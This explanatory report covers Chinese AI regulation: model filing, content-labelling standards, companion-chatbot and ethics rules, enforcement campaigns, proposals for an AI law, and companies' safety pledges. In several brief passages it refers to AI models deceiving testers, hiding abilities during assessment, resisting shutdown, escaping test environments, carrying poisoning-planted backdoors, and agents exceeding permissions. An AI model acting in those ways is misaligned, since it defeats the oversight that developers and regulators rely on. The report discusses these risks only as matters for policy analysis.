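Local governments can make filing profitable for the applicant. Dozens of cities offer one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing, according to Qian. In Shanghai, Xuhui District raised its maximum from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. Many schemes have further conditions, so a small company cannot rely on getting the money. Because of these rewards, growth in filings may reflect competition for subsidies as well as demand for new AI services.

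### Is filing a licence under another name?

Officially, filing is not a licence, and the Interim Measures cover permits in a separate article, which requires one only where another law or regulation does. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that, according to lawyers, many AI firms in practice did not need a licence before launch and only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices.

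Sheehan, whom Bit Wise quotes alongside Zhang, argued nearly the opposite. He said regulators had turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. Bit Wise's interviews support him on the central point, that officials get access to a model before launch and can keep it offline. One lawyer said a company could not really "fail", because it could always adjust its model and try again, but a review that never ends would still keep a start-up from launching its product.

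Sheehan's description fits the full filing better, because Guangzhou's procedure has two levels of review and the provider receives a number only after both. Zhang's description better fits algorithm filing and the registration of applications, neither of which normally involves such demanding tests.

Published standards arguably make the system more predictable than ordinary licensing. A company knows roughly how many questions to prepare and what pass rate to aim for, so it can find problems before officials do. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce companies' compliance costs.

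GB/T 45654 makes preparation more predictable, but meeting its thresholds does not oblige the CAC to approve a service. The CAC does not publish the questions its testers use, and Sabio notes that no single public checklist covers every province. A company can therefore know how to prepare a good application and still not know when, or whether, it will be able to launch.

### Downloadable models and business products

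The Interim Measures do not mention model weights, the files that users download to run an open-weight model. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop generative AI but do not offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. A developer that only publishes weights therefore has a good argument that it does not need to file. If it also runs a public chatbot or API with the same model, the Measures apply to that service.

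When a model's weights can be downloaded, the duty to file falls on whoever uses them to run a public service. That company must test the model and add filters, but a person who runs the same model privately does not have to, which leaves a gap in protection. Even if the original developer has filed its own chatbot, that chatbot's filters do not come with the downloaded weights.

It is less clear whether business products need filing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested in *China issues generative AI regulations* (2023) that products for companies might be exempt. That is easiest to argue for a tool that only a company's own employees use. A model that businesses reach through an API is more likely to need filing, especially if their customers use it too. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials had sometimes interpreted "public" to include products intended only for business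 customers.

Many suppliers to businesses do file their algorithms. Of the 3,739 algorithm records that Trivium China collected, 1,104 were for tools offered to other businesses. Baidu, for example, made one filing for its ERNIE consumer chatbot and another for the products it sells to companies.

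## Which safety duties are mandatory, and how are they enforced?

Besides filing with the CAC, Chinese AI companies must label what their systems generate, protect children who use companion chatbots, and review research projects for ethical risks. Agencies enforce the rules mainly by removing content, accounts and apps. The violations they have publicised include fake news, impersonation, pornography and unfiled models, but none has involved frontier risks.

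### Labels on AI-generated content

The labelling duty comes from two documents that took effect on 1 September 2025. The CAC and several other agencies issued the labelling measures, a departmental rule that sets out who must add or check labels. GB 45438-2025, a mandatory national standard, specifies what a label contains and where it goes. Article 11 of the measures, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), requires providers to follow mandatory standards, so a company that uses the wrong format breaches both documents.

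A visible label is text, sound or a graphic that tells people AI made the content. A hidden label is information stored in the file, which most people never see. The table lists the standard's main requirements for visible labels, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*.

| Content | Visible label |
|---|---|
| Text | Words such as "AI-generated", or a superscript "AI", at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between |
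| Image | Words at an edge or corner, at least 5% as tall as the image's shortest side |
| Audio | A spoken notice, or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI" |
| Video | Words at an edge or corner of the opening frame, at least 5% as tall as its shortest side and on screen for at least two seconds |
| Chat window | Words that stay on screen near the content or elsewhere in the window |

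On images and videos, the words must mention both AI and generation or synthesis, so a company cannot simply add its logo.

The hidden label goes into the file's metadata, in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). It records whether AI made the content, which service generated it, which platform published it, and the number each gave it. The measures encourage but do not require digital watermarks, which are signals embedded in the picture or sound itself.

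Visible labels are compulsory for services that could confuse or mislead the public. The standard's typical examples include chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping, music tools and image generators. A service may provide a copy without a visible label if a user asks for one and the user agreement states that the user is then responsible for labelling. The service must keep records for at least six months. This exception does not cover the hidden label.

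### One image from creation to upload

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a picture of a flooded street, and the result is 1,024 pixels wide and 1,536 high. The service must put text at least 52 pixels high, such as "AI-generated", at an edge or corner. It must also write the hidden label, which contains the value 1 for AI-generated content, the service's name or code, and a unique number for the picture. Because no platform has published the picture yet, the service also enters its own name and number in the fields meant for the platform. If the user downloads the picture, the file must still contain the visible label.

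She then posts the picture on a social network, where she has to declare that AI made it and use the platform's labelling tool. The platform checks the metadata, finds the value 1 and adds a prominent notice next to the post. It also enters its own name and number in the hidden label. An investigator could later trace the picture to the company that generated it and the platform that published it.

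If she posts a screenshot instead, the hidden label is lost, and the platform has to rely on weaker evidence:

| What the platform finds | Value in the hidden label | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden label identifying AI content | 1 | AI generated this |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI content | 2 | AI may have generated this |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | 3 | The platform suspects that AI generated this |

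The labelling system works best when users aren't trying to deceive anyone. If someone crops out the visible label, takes a screenshot to remove the hidden one, and doesn't declare that the content is AI-generated, the platform has to rely on its detection software. The measures prohibit maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and providing tools for doing so. The standard also lets companies add a digital signature, which can reveal changes to a hidden label but doesn't help once the label has been removed.

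Before listing an app, app stores must also ask whether it offers generative AI and, if it does, examine its labelling documents. Providers must submit information about labelling when they file an algorithm or undergo a safety assessment.

A little evidence suggests that labels help. A team at a university in western China found that users' readiness to question content of unknown origin rose by nearly 40% after the rules took effect, according to *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), an article in Procuratorial Daily, the newspaper of China's prosecutors. In a single cross-border case of AI-generated fake news, hidden labels helped the team cut the time needed to trace those responsible from an average of 72 hours to 12. The article doesn't name the university or describe the team's method. It also reports that many AI-made short videos, posts and livestreams still have no label.

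The measures set no fines of their own. Article 13 leaves penalties to the internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities, which must apply other laws and rules. Breaching the standard also triggers the sales ban that applies to every mandatory standard. Geopolitechs argues that such standards can matter more than legal provisions to companies' compliance staff, because they answer practical questions that laws leave open.

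### Companion chatbots, ethics reviews and the Cybersecurity Law

Binding AI rules from 2026 cover companion chatbots and research ethics. The Cybersecurity Law ranks above both, but its AI clause only states policy.

| | Companion services measures | Ethics review measures | Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | CAC and four other agencies | MIIT and nine other institutions | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress |
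| Date | Issued 10 April 2026, in force 15 July 2026 | Issued 2 April 2026 | Added in 2025 |
| Who has to act | Providers of companion chatbots | Universities, research institutes and companies | The state |
| New duties for companies? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalties | Those available for departmental rules, such as warnings, correction orders and suspension | Those available for departmental rules | None for this clause |

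The companion rule applies to services that offer "continuous emotional interaction". It leaves out everyday tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants, as Concordia AI explains. The strictest duties protect minors:

- Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual family members or other virtual intimate relationships.
- They need a parent's consent before a child under 14 can use the service.
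- They have to offer separate modes for different age groups.
- They may not generate content for minors that could lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, cause extreme emotions or encourage bad habits.

When a user of any age is in serious danger, for example because of suicidal thoughts, the provider must step in, offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The December 2025 draft would have required a human to take over the conversation.

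These protections depend on what kind of service a child uses. The rule exempts tutoring bots, although a teenager can confide in one as easily as in a companion app. Providers also need to know which users are minors, or the ban on virtual partners will only stop children who give their real age.

Under the ethics measures, an institution's AI ethics committee must review projects before they go ahead. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that phrase. An institution can pay an outside centre to carry out the review. Certain high-risk projects need a further review by experts, and the same centre may not carry out both reviews of one project.

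The 2026 measures adapt an existing procedure to AI, since the draft that Geopolitechs translated cited the law on scientific and technological progress and a set of general ethics review measures. They could catch risks that chatbot filing misses, because a committee examines research before there is any public product. But an institution that uses its own committee judges its own projects, and a company may be reluctant to stop research it has already paid for.

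AI Safety in China concluded that Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law introduced no new legal requirements. A company cannot breach Article 20 by releasing a dangerous model, although the law's general network security duties still apply.

The mandatory standards planned for agent applications, companion chatbots and humanoid robots will add duties. The agent standard could matter most for loss of control, but none of the three is specifically about weapons, deception or a model's ability to copy itself.

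### What the CAC's campaign removed

The CAC enforces many of its rules through campaigns, in which local offices and platforms focus on a list of problems for several months. In April 2026 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI, part of its yearly *Qinglang* ("clear and bright") series. It also set up a website where the public could report violations, according to *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), a German-language report on the state portal China.org.cn.

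The first of the campaign's two phases dealt mainly with AI products and the companies behind them, targeting problems such as models without a filing, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels, according to Legal Daily's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026). The second focused on people who used AI to spread false information or violent and vulgar content, impersonate others, harm minors or run fake accounts.

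| | Phase one, reported 6 July 2026 | Phase two, reported 2 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI products, websites and apps dealt with | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts dealt with | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| AI-related goods taken off sale | More than 1,300 | No figure |
| Open-source datasets removed | 9 | No figure |

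*中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, gives both sets of figures. Together the two phases removed over 11.6 million items and dealt with about 75,000 accounts.

The campaign's count of 14,000 products is far higher than the 1,586 filed services and registered applications on the CAC's public lists at the end of June. One explanation is that the campaign counted individual agents as well as websites and apps. A platform can host thousands of small agents made by its users, so the number of companies could be much smaller than the number of products.

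The CAC has not said how many cases each type of violation accounted for. Most of its published examples concern content, however. The CAC's notice of 2 September describes seven kinds of case, and six concern people who used social media accounts to:

1. rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with AI and invent crude plots to attract viewers
2. publish false information, including fake scenes of disasters and rescues
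3. impersonate public figures with swapped faces or cloned voices
4. publish violent, frightening or vulgar material
5. make harmful videos for children or about them
6. promote software that runs fake accounts automatically

The seventh kind concerns AI products. Several agents had pornographic or other harmful material in their cover images, descriptions or conversations. The CAC said operators who refused to correct such problems could face a warning, a fine, removal from app stores or closure. It did not say how large the fines could be or how many operators it had fined.

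Platforms did much of the enforcement themselves. The CAC wrote that the social media accounts had been dealt with "according to law and agreement", which suggests that platforms partly relied on their own terms of service. An influencer can therefore lose an account without an official fine. Douyin, Weibo, Xiaohongshu and other platforms also added to the collections of faces, voices and banned material that their detection systems use, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

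Some companies changed their products or procedures. Huawei began checking the filings and labels of generative AI services in its app store, and DeepSeek added software to detect anomalies when it collects and prepares training data. In Zhejiang province, officials advised major platforms individually on compliance and investigated problem apps.

Authorities have also enforced labelling separately. 香港中通社 reports that another operation dealt with 13,421 accounts over false information without AI labels, though officials may have cared more about the false information than the missing labels.

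None of the seven kinds of case concerns frontier risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, deceiving its developers or escaping a test environment. Data poisoning comes closest, because an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor, but the CAC did not say what was wrong with the nine datasets it removed. The CAC may have announced no frontier-risk cases partly because the binding rules contain few specific duties on such risks. An official can easily order a company to add a missing label, but would have a harder time finding a rule that requires a company to test whether its model resists shutdown.

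### Police, prosecutors and courts

The police have also acted against AI companies under existing law. Procuratorial Daily reports that in September 2025 the Ministry of Public Security found that a supplier of AI training data had processed facial and other sensitive biometric data without first assessing the effect on people's privacy. Local police imposed an administrative penalty on the company and ordered it to correct the problem.

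In August 2025, the prosecutor's office in Xuhui District, Shanghai, found that a company's model would generate pictures of soldiers smoking, with tattoos or in revealing clothes. According to a newspaper report, these pictures seriously damaged the armed forces' reputation. The report mentions no fine or court judgment.

The general laws can cover new practices that no AI rule mentions. In April 2026, news that a company had turned a former employee into a digital worker caused public debate. Wu Xuan, a legal scholar at Shanghai Normal University, told a newspaper that voices, faces and distinctive ways of speaking are personal information, so an employer needs the person's consent to collect them.

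Courts can make only limited use of departmental rules such as the Interim Measures for generative AI. Zeng Lin, a lawyer in Hangzhou, said a judge could cite the Measures as evidence of how careful a company should have been, but not as the direct legal basis for deciding who owns a copyright or has infringed it. Copyright law has no provision on training AI models, so Zeng expects any clear rule to come from a revised copyright law, judicial interpretations and guiding cases.

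It is also unsettled who pays when an AI system harms someone. Internet companies used to argue that technology is neutral and that they could not control how customers used it. Pan Jingui, a law professor in Chongqing, thinks this defence fails for generative AI, because developers choose the training data, design the model and filter its answers. Zeng proposes deciding who is responsible by asking who controls the technology, who profits from it and who could foresee the harm. The answer to all three may be the provider for a chatbot, but the answers could be different people for an open-weight model that someone else has modified.

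### Why China has no general AI law

In May 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards a draft of a general AI law, as DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* recounts. That summer a team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published the first version of its model law.

The wording of official plans has since changed several times. In 2025, after one such change, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan argued that AI legislation was evolving rather than stalling. According to AI Safety in China, she saw a move towards updating many laws to deal with AI instead of rushing out a separate AI law, and suggested revising the Road Traffic Safety Law as an example. In August 2026 the legislature reviewed a draft revision of that law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law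 against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Two plans published on 11 May 2026 again raised expectations of a general law. The State Council said it would speed up "comprehensive legislation" on the healthy development of AI. The legislature was less definite and set no deadline. It asked the responsible bodies to research and draft AI legislation, and said it would schedule a review depending on circumstances, Legal Daily reports.

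In November, a planning commission official promised legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, in addition to a general AI law, Caixin reported. She also promised safety standards and ethical rules for every stage of an AI system's life. Even if a general law passes, companies will probably still have to follow many separate rules.

### The case for waiting

The main argument against legislating now is that a unified AI law would be too rigid to keep up with fast-changing technology. According to Concordia AI, two articles in state media made this case in April 2026, arguing that "conditions are not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one was "not advisable".

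Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that he supports a general law eventually, but that its timing should depend on how well legislators understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work. Until then, he prefers rules for particular uses, because the risks differ so much between industries that a law covering them all might contain only vague principles. He says court cases, local legislation and pilot programs could meanwhile show which rules work.

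In August 2026, Hangzhou published a draft regulation to promote its AI industry, with a separate chapter on open-source AI, according to 每日商报's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (2026). The draft would introduce graded safety assessments for open-source projects and a way to exempt open-source data from some liability. If the city adopts it, national legislators could learn whether the assessments catch serious problems before imposing them on the whole country.

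But waiting has drawbacks, because several ministries can make overlapping demands on the same company and their rules have less authority than a law. Zhi himself wants the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment moved into higher-level legislation when the time is right. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) makes the same point. Li Shiliang, a member of the National People's Congress who heads the Sichuan lawyers' association, told Procuratorial Daily that a comprehensive law would be necessary in the long run.

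Several scholars take positions in between. Li Xueyao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University would mostly amend existing laws, repeatedly finding problems, revising rules and trying them out. Liu Yanhong, a criminal law professor, thinks a single unified law would not suit the speed of AI development in China, and a scattered set of rules could not deal with AI's risks systematically. She instead proposes a coordinated system that grades risks and keeps some flexibility. Most participants therefore agree that China needs more AI legislation, and disagree mainly about how much of it belongs in one law.

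### How the scholars' drafts treat extreme risks

At least four groups of legal scholars have published proposals that show what a future AI law might contain. The groups are from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), Nanjing University and Zhejiang University.

| Group | Proposal | Approach to extreme risks | Who is responsible |
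|---|---|---|---|
| CASS | Outline of Model Law 4.0, spring 2026 | Specific duties to prevent catastrophic failures | Mainly developers, for extreme risks |
| CUPL | Scholars' draft, 2024; article on research topics, spring 2026 | The article calls for standards, warnings and emergency plans | Developers, providers and users, each for their own activities |
| Nanjing | Basic Law 1.0, April 2026 | Includes systemic risk in a broad high-risk class | Developers, providers, deployers and users, with separate duties |
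| Zhejiang | Expert draft 1.0, September 2026 | Grades whether a system suits its task; bans some uses | Depends partly on that grading |

CASS addresses extreme risks most directly. According to Concordia AI, its outline would require developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products depend, to monitor and assess their systems and take technical measures against catastrophe. The outline names loss of control and failures that spread between systems as possible causes. The duties would cover a model's whole life and extend to agents. CASS described ten planned changes without publishing the full text, so the outline doesn't show what penalty a developer would face.

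CUPL's 2024 draft was more general. Article 7 would make developers, providers and users liable for their own activities, according to AGORA's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*. Article 9 would require developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and set up human supervision, according to CSET's translation. By spring 2026 the group had become more worried, writing that AI risks were moving from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". It called for accountability for extreme risks, including misuse and loss of control.

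The Nanjing group proposed a much shorter law, at 13 pages against about 30 for each of the older drafts. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued for four parallel laws: a basic law and separate laws on risk, innovation and the use of AI by public bodies. The Nanjing draft is the basic law. It bans uses such as terrorism and the manipulation of minors, and classifies uses in courts, hospitals and critical infrastructure as high-risk. The high-risk class also includes systems whose capacity for mass dissemination, automated decisions or social mobilisation could cause systemic risk. These categories would fit a system that spreads disinformation better than a model that hides its abilities during a test.

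Concordia AI concluded that any future national law had become more likely to cover extreme risks. The two oldest groups now share experts as well as concerns, which gives that conclusion some support. But agreement among scholars is only indirect evidence of what ministries want, and state media published articles in April opposing any systematic law.

### Zhejiang's new draft

The Zhejiang group published its draft on 24 September 2026, after about six months of work and five rounds of revision. The group had cut the text from 174 articles to 99, according to Red Star News' *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). The researchers visited more than 20 companies and consulted ministries. Scholars told Caixin that the draft responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms.

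Sun Xiaoxia, who leads the university's institute for digital law, bases the draft on how well a system suits its task. Assessors would grade three things:

- **What the system can do**, in four levels from assisting a person to acting autonomously. The grade takes account of the tools the system can use and how long it can run without a break.
- **How reliable its judgment is**, in four levels. Assessors would look at accuracy, security, the ability to notice unusual inputs, and whether a person can take over.
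- **How much the task matters**, in three levels. The draft would presume that tasks affecting life, liberty, major property or public safety have a high impact.

An agent might be able to control a factory's machines for days but often fail to notice when a sensor breaks. Under this scheme, it could be acceptable for planning deliveries but not for operating a furnace. Its owner could move it to an easier task instead of scrapping it. Developers would have to repeat the assessment when the model or its use changes.

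Sun argues that risk comes from a mismatch between system and task, not from how powerful the system is. This works well for the factory agent but less well for a model that can design a dangerous virus, because the danger lies largely in the capability and a criminal will ignore the task the developer approved it for. The argument has the same weakness for models that deceive their testers, since a model that behaves well only during assessment would be graded too high for reliability. The draft bans some uses entirely, but a ban cannot by itself stop someone who has downloaded the weights.

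Liability is also unsettled. Sun says the group still has to work out how to test the reliability of a system's judgment, how large a gap counts as a mismatch, and how the result should affect existing compensation rules. If a hospital uses a system that its developer graded as suitable and the system misses a tumour, the grade could protect the developer or be evidence that the developer assessed the system badly.

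According to Concordia AI, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University argue that open-weight models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could quickly change this. They propose a permanent centre where industry, safety experts and regulators would assess open models by how capable they are and how widely they could spread. The highest category would cover models that could pose a serious threat in the hands of malicious people.

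## What have Chinese AI companies promised?

Leading Chinese AI companies have promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and tell the public what their models can and cannot do. Very few have promised to hold back a model that turns out to be too dangerous. Bodies with ties to the state organised most of these pledges, and a company that breaks one faces no set penalty.

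| Date | Pledge | Organiser | Who signed | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | British and South Korean governments | 16 companies at first, including Zhipu | Severe risks from the most capable models |
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | AIIA | 17 Chinese companies | Safety teams, testing, data, transparency |
| July 2025 | China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework | CnAISDA, led by CAICT | The announcement names no companies | The same, plus misuse and international cooperation |
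| February 2026 | Agent safety commitments | AIIA | 13 companies | Safety of AI agents |
| July 2026 | Convention on agents and personal information | Two committees of the Internet Society of China | 31 companies | Personal data that agents handle |
| November 2026 | Convention on the development of agents | China Federation of Internet Societies | 20 founding organisations | Connecting agents, keeping them safe and spreading their use |

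Some companies have also backed statements on narrower subjects. In July 2025, CAICT, Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and others launched an initiative on open-source models, according to City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business*. The initiative calls for safety standards, secure infrastructure, responsible use and international cooperation. That September, 40 companies, research institutes and law firms, including MiniMax, Alibaba, Xiaomi and iFlytek, backed a consensus on protecting minors, according to MLex's *Chinese AI firms, tech giants back ethical norms to protect minors* (2025).

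### From a 2019 draft to the Seoul summit

The AIIA, the industry alliance that CAICT runs, drafted a joint pledge on self-discipline in 2019. Its working groups, led by CAICT officials, also made policy recommendations in 2019 and 2020. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that this work laid the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Those rules did come later, but that alone does not show how much regulators took from the alliance.

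The most demanding promise by a Chinese company came from outside China. On 21 May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, the start-up Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and 15 foreign companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), Zhipu undertook to:

- set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and monitor how close its models come to them
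- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risks that low
- publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025
- have people inside and outside the company look for severe dangers by attacking its models, a practice known as red-teaming

The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer, but only Zhipu signed there. In February 2025 the British government added more names to the list, and MLex (2025) named MiniMax among the new Chinese signatories. By that spring three Chinese companies had signed, according to AI Safety in China. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

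### The six commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AIIA's own AI Safety Commitments. In plain words, each company promised to do six things:

1. **Manage risk.** Put someone in charge of AI safety, set up a specialist team, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and manage risks from development to deployment. Take "appropriate" precautions when releasing open-source models.
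2. **Test models.** Have specialists red-team each model before releasing or updating it. For large models, concentrate on general abilities such as reasoning, and on uses in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. **Protect data.** Look for poisoned training data, encrypt business data, and stop models from revealing trade secrets or users' private information.
4. **Secure the infrastructure.** Monitor the hardware and software that run AI systems, try to break into them regularly, and prepare an emergency plan.
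5. **Be open.** Tell the public about safety practices and about each model's abilities, limits and possible risks.
6. **Study new risks.** Research the dangers of agents and robots, including bias and behaviour that people cannot control, and share the results.

Most of China's best-known AI developers signed the commitments. They include Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's Volcano Engine; the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI; and the older AI companies iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm. The security firm 360, the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom also signed. The English version of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists DeepSeek as "Beijing DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not on this first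 list.

Much of the wording lets the companies decide what they have to do. Each signatory sets its own "realistic" level of acceptable risk, and nobody has to approve it. The promise to test is firmer because it applies to every release and update. But it singles out ordinary commercial uses, where a mistake could seriously harm a patient or a bank customer, and does not mention testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

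### How they differ from the Seoul commitments

Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the two texts, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably directly inspired the Chinese one. Both include commitments to red-teaming, openness about a model's limits and research on risks. They differ most on what a company must do when it finds a serious danger.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
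|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Companies define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain why and give examples | Companies set "realistic" risk baselines, which need not cover severe risks |
| Halting development | Companies stop if they cannot keep risks below the thresholds | No such promise |
| Safety framework | Companies publish one by February 2025 | No framework required, but companies disclose their safety practices |
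| Outside testing | Companies use external red-teaming and consider results from independent evaluators and governments where appropriate | Specialists test the models, but they can all be employees |

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives accurate instructions for making a dangerous virus, and that no safeguard reliably stops it. If the company had signed the Seoul commitments and set a sensible threshold, it would have to withhold the model. If it had signed only the AIIA commitments, it could release the model after testing it, recording the danger and warning the public in the documentation, and still argue that it had complied.

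The Seoul promise also has weaknesses. Each company sets its own thresholds, and a lax threshold can make the promise to stop almost meaningless. Companies may keep information from the public if it is commercially sensitive enough. They also only have to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks.

Singer suggests that the Chinese text left out red lines because the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. Investors and companies still remembered the government's crackdown on technology firms during the pandemic years, and a promise to halt development might have looked like another crackdown. This explanation is plausible, but at least one Chinese company, Zhipu, had already accepted such a promise in Seoul.

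The AIIA text does contain fuller promises on data and infrastructure. It also specifically covers open-source releases, which matter more for Chinese developers than for most of the Western companies that signed in Seoul. However, it does not define "appropriate" precautions, which could mean anything from a usage licence to removing dangerous knowledge before release.

### What changed in 2025

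CAICT presented a revised version on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research centre under MIIT. CnAISDA, the network of Chinese institutions that deals with foreign AI safety institutes, hosted the session. It was the conference's first plenary devoted to AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. An official from a centre under the planning commission gave a speech, and the guests included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning.

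CAICT's announcement, which the cybersecurity site 安全内参 republished in full, describes two additions. A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, public education and narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not. The sixth commitment now includes a promise to assess how people could misuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. Such misuse could include using AI for help with biological weapons, although the text does not name any field.

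The 2025 revision also removed the 2024 version's references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements" from the sixth commitment. The new text is stronger on misuse by people but no longer explicitly mentions AI that people cannot control. The omission may have been accidental, since Chinese officials were not losing interest in agents, and the AIIA organised a separate pledge on them seven months later.

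The revised version still contains no thresholds and no promise to halt. The lack of thresholds is surprising because CnAISDA, which launched this version, had called in its founding document for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten humanity, according to AI Frontiers.

### What the signatories disclosed

CAICT asked the companies that signed the AIIA commitments in December 2024 to send in details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT wanted to compile good practices for the industry. CAICT also encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as examples. Unlike the AIIA commitments, both documents tie safeguards to levels of risk.

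In July 2025, about seven months after signing, DeepSeek and other large companies released their own accounts of how they had carried out the commitments. In an announcement later that month, CAICT praised the voluntary commitments and their results in general terms, but did not name any company, give any test results or say who had failed to report. It listed further disclosure, testing and verification as next steps, which suggests that nobody had yet systematically checked the companies' accounts.

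A disclosure of this kind can show that a company has a safety team or a set of test questions, but it is much weaker evidence that the team can delay a launch or that the questions would reveal a dangerous ability. CAICT asked for the kind of details that would help an outsider judge, so the value of its request depends on how much of the material the companies make public.

### Did DeepSeek drop out?

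AI Frontiers treated the July 2025 framework as a second round of commitments and reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from it. Readers could easily conclude that DeepSeek had withdrawn its promises. The opposing view is that the framework was only the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, that no company had signed it yet, and that DeepSeek had just shown its continued support by disclosing what it had done.

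CAICT's announcement supports the second view on the main point. It names the four institutions that presented the framework but lists no company as a signatory, so DeepSeek's absence is no more significant than Alibaba's or Huawei's. CAICT also said it would work with "the signing companies" to put the framework into practice, probably meaning the companies that signed in December 2024, which include DeepSeek.

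The framework consists of seven commitments written as first-person promises, and its introduction calls them a code of conduct, so "work plan" is not a good description either. A company could sign it. DeepSeek's signature on the 2024 commitments stands, and the July announcement is not meaningful evidence that the company has changed its mind. A refusal to sign the framework would be, if CAICT later collected signatures.

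### Promises about agents

In early February 2026, 13 companies signed the AIIA's safety commitments on agents, just as officials began warning about OpenClaw. Two more pledges on agents followed that year, each from a different association.

The Internet Society of China released a convention on AI agents and personal information at a forum in Beijing in July. The first 31 signatories included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Tencent, Ant Group, Baidu and others signed a separate pact on mini-programs, the small apps that run inside larger ones such as WeChat.

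Agents need a separate privacy promise because they often move data between services. A user who asks an agent to book a doctor's appointment may give it access to a calendar, an identity number and a medical history, and the agent may pass some of this to the hospital's booking system. CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, said companies must control risks at every stage, including when they collect, store and process data, according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026). The convention is meant to fill a gap in the rules specific to agents, but China's general law on personal information already applies to the signatories. A company that ignores the convention may therefore also be breaking that law.

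The newest pledge, published on 4 November 2026 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, is broader. CAICT and 19 other organisations drafted the convention on the development of agents, and its eight measures deal with:

1. trust between agents
2. infrastructure to connect them
3. making different companies' agents work together
4. safety
5. governance
6. users' rights
7. use across the economy
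8. wider access to the technology

Half of these mainly concern building a market in which agents can find and use one another. Ao Li, a deputy head of CAICT, told Science and Technology Daily that connections between different companies' agents were still in technical trials. So the founders were agreeing on rules for a market that hardly exists yet, which is easier than changing products that already make money.

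The safety measure is more specific than anything in the December 2024 commitments. It calls for companies to assess risks in advance, monitor agents while they run, control their behaviour and cut them off when something goes wrong. Companies should also try to ensure that models, plugins and skills (add-ons that teach an agent a task) come from reliable sources, and should share information about risks and deal with them jointly. The stated dangers include agents that exceed their permissions, leak private information or behave uncontrollably.

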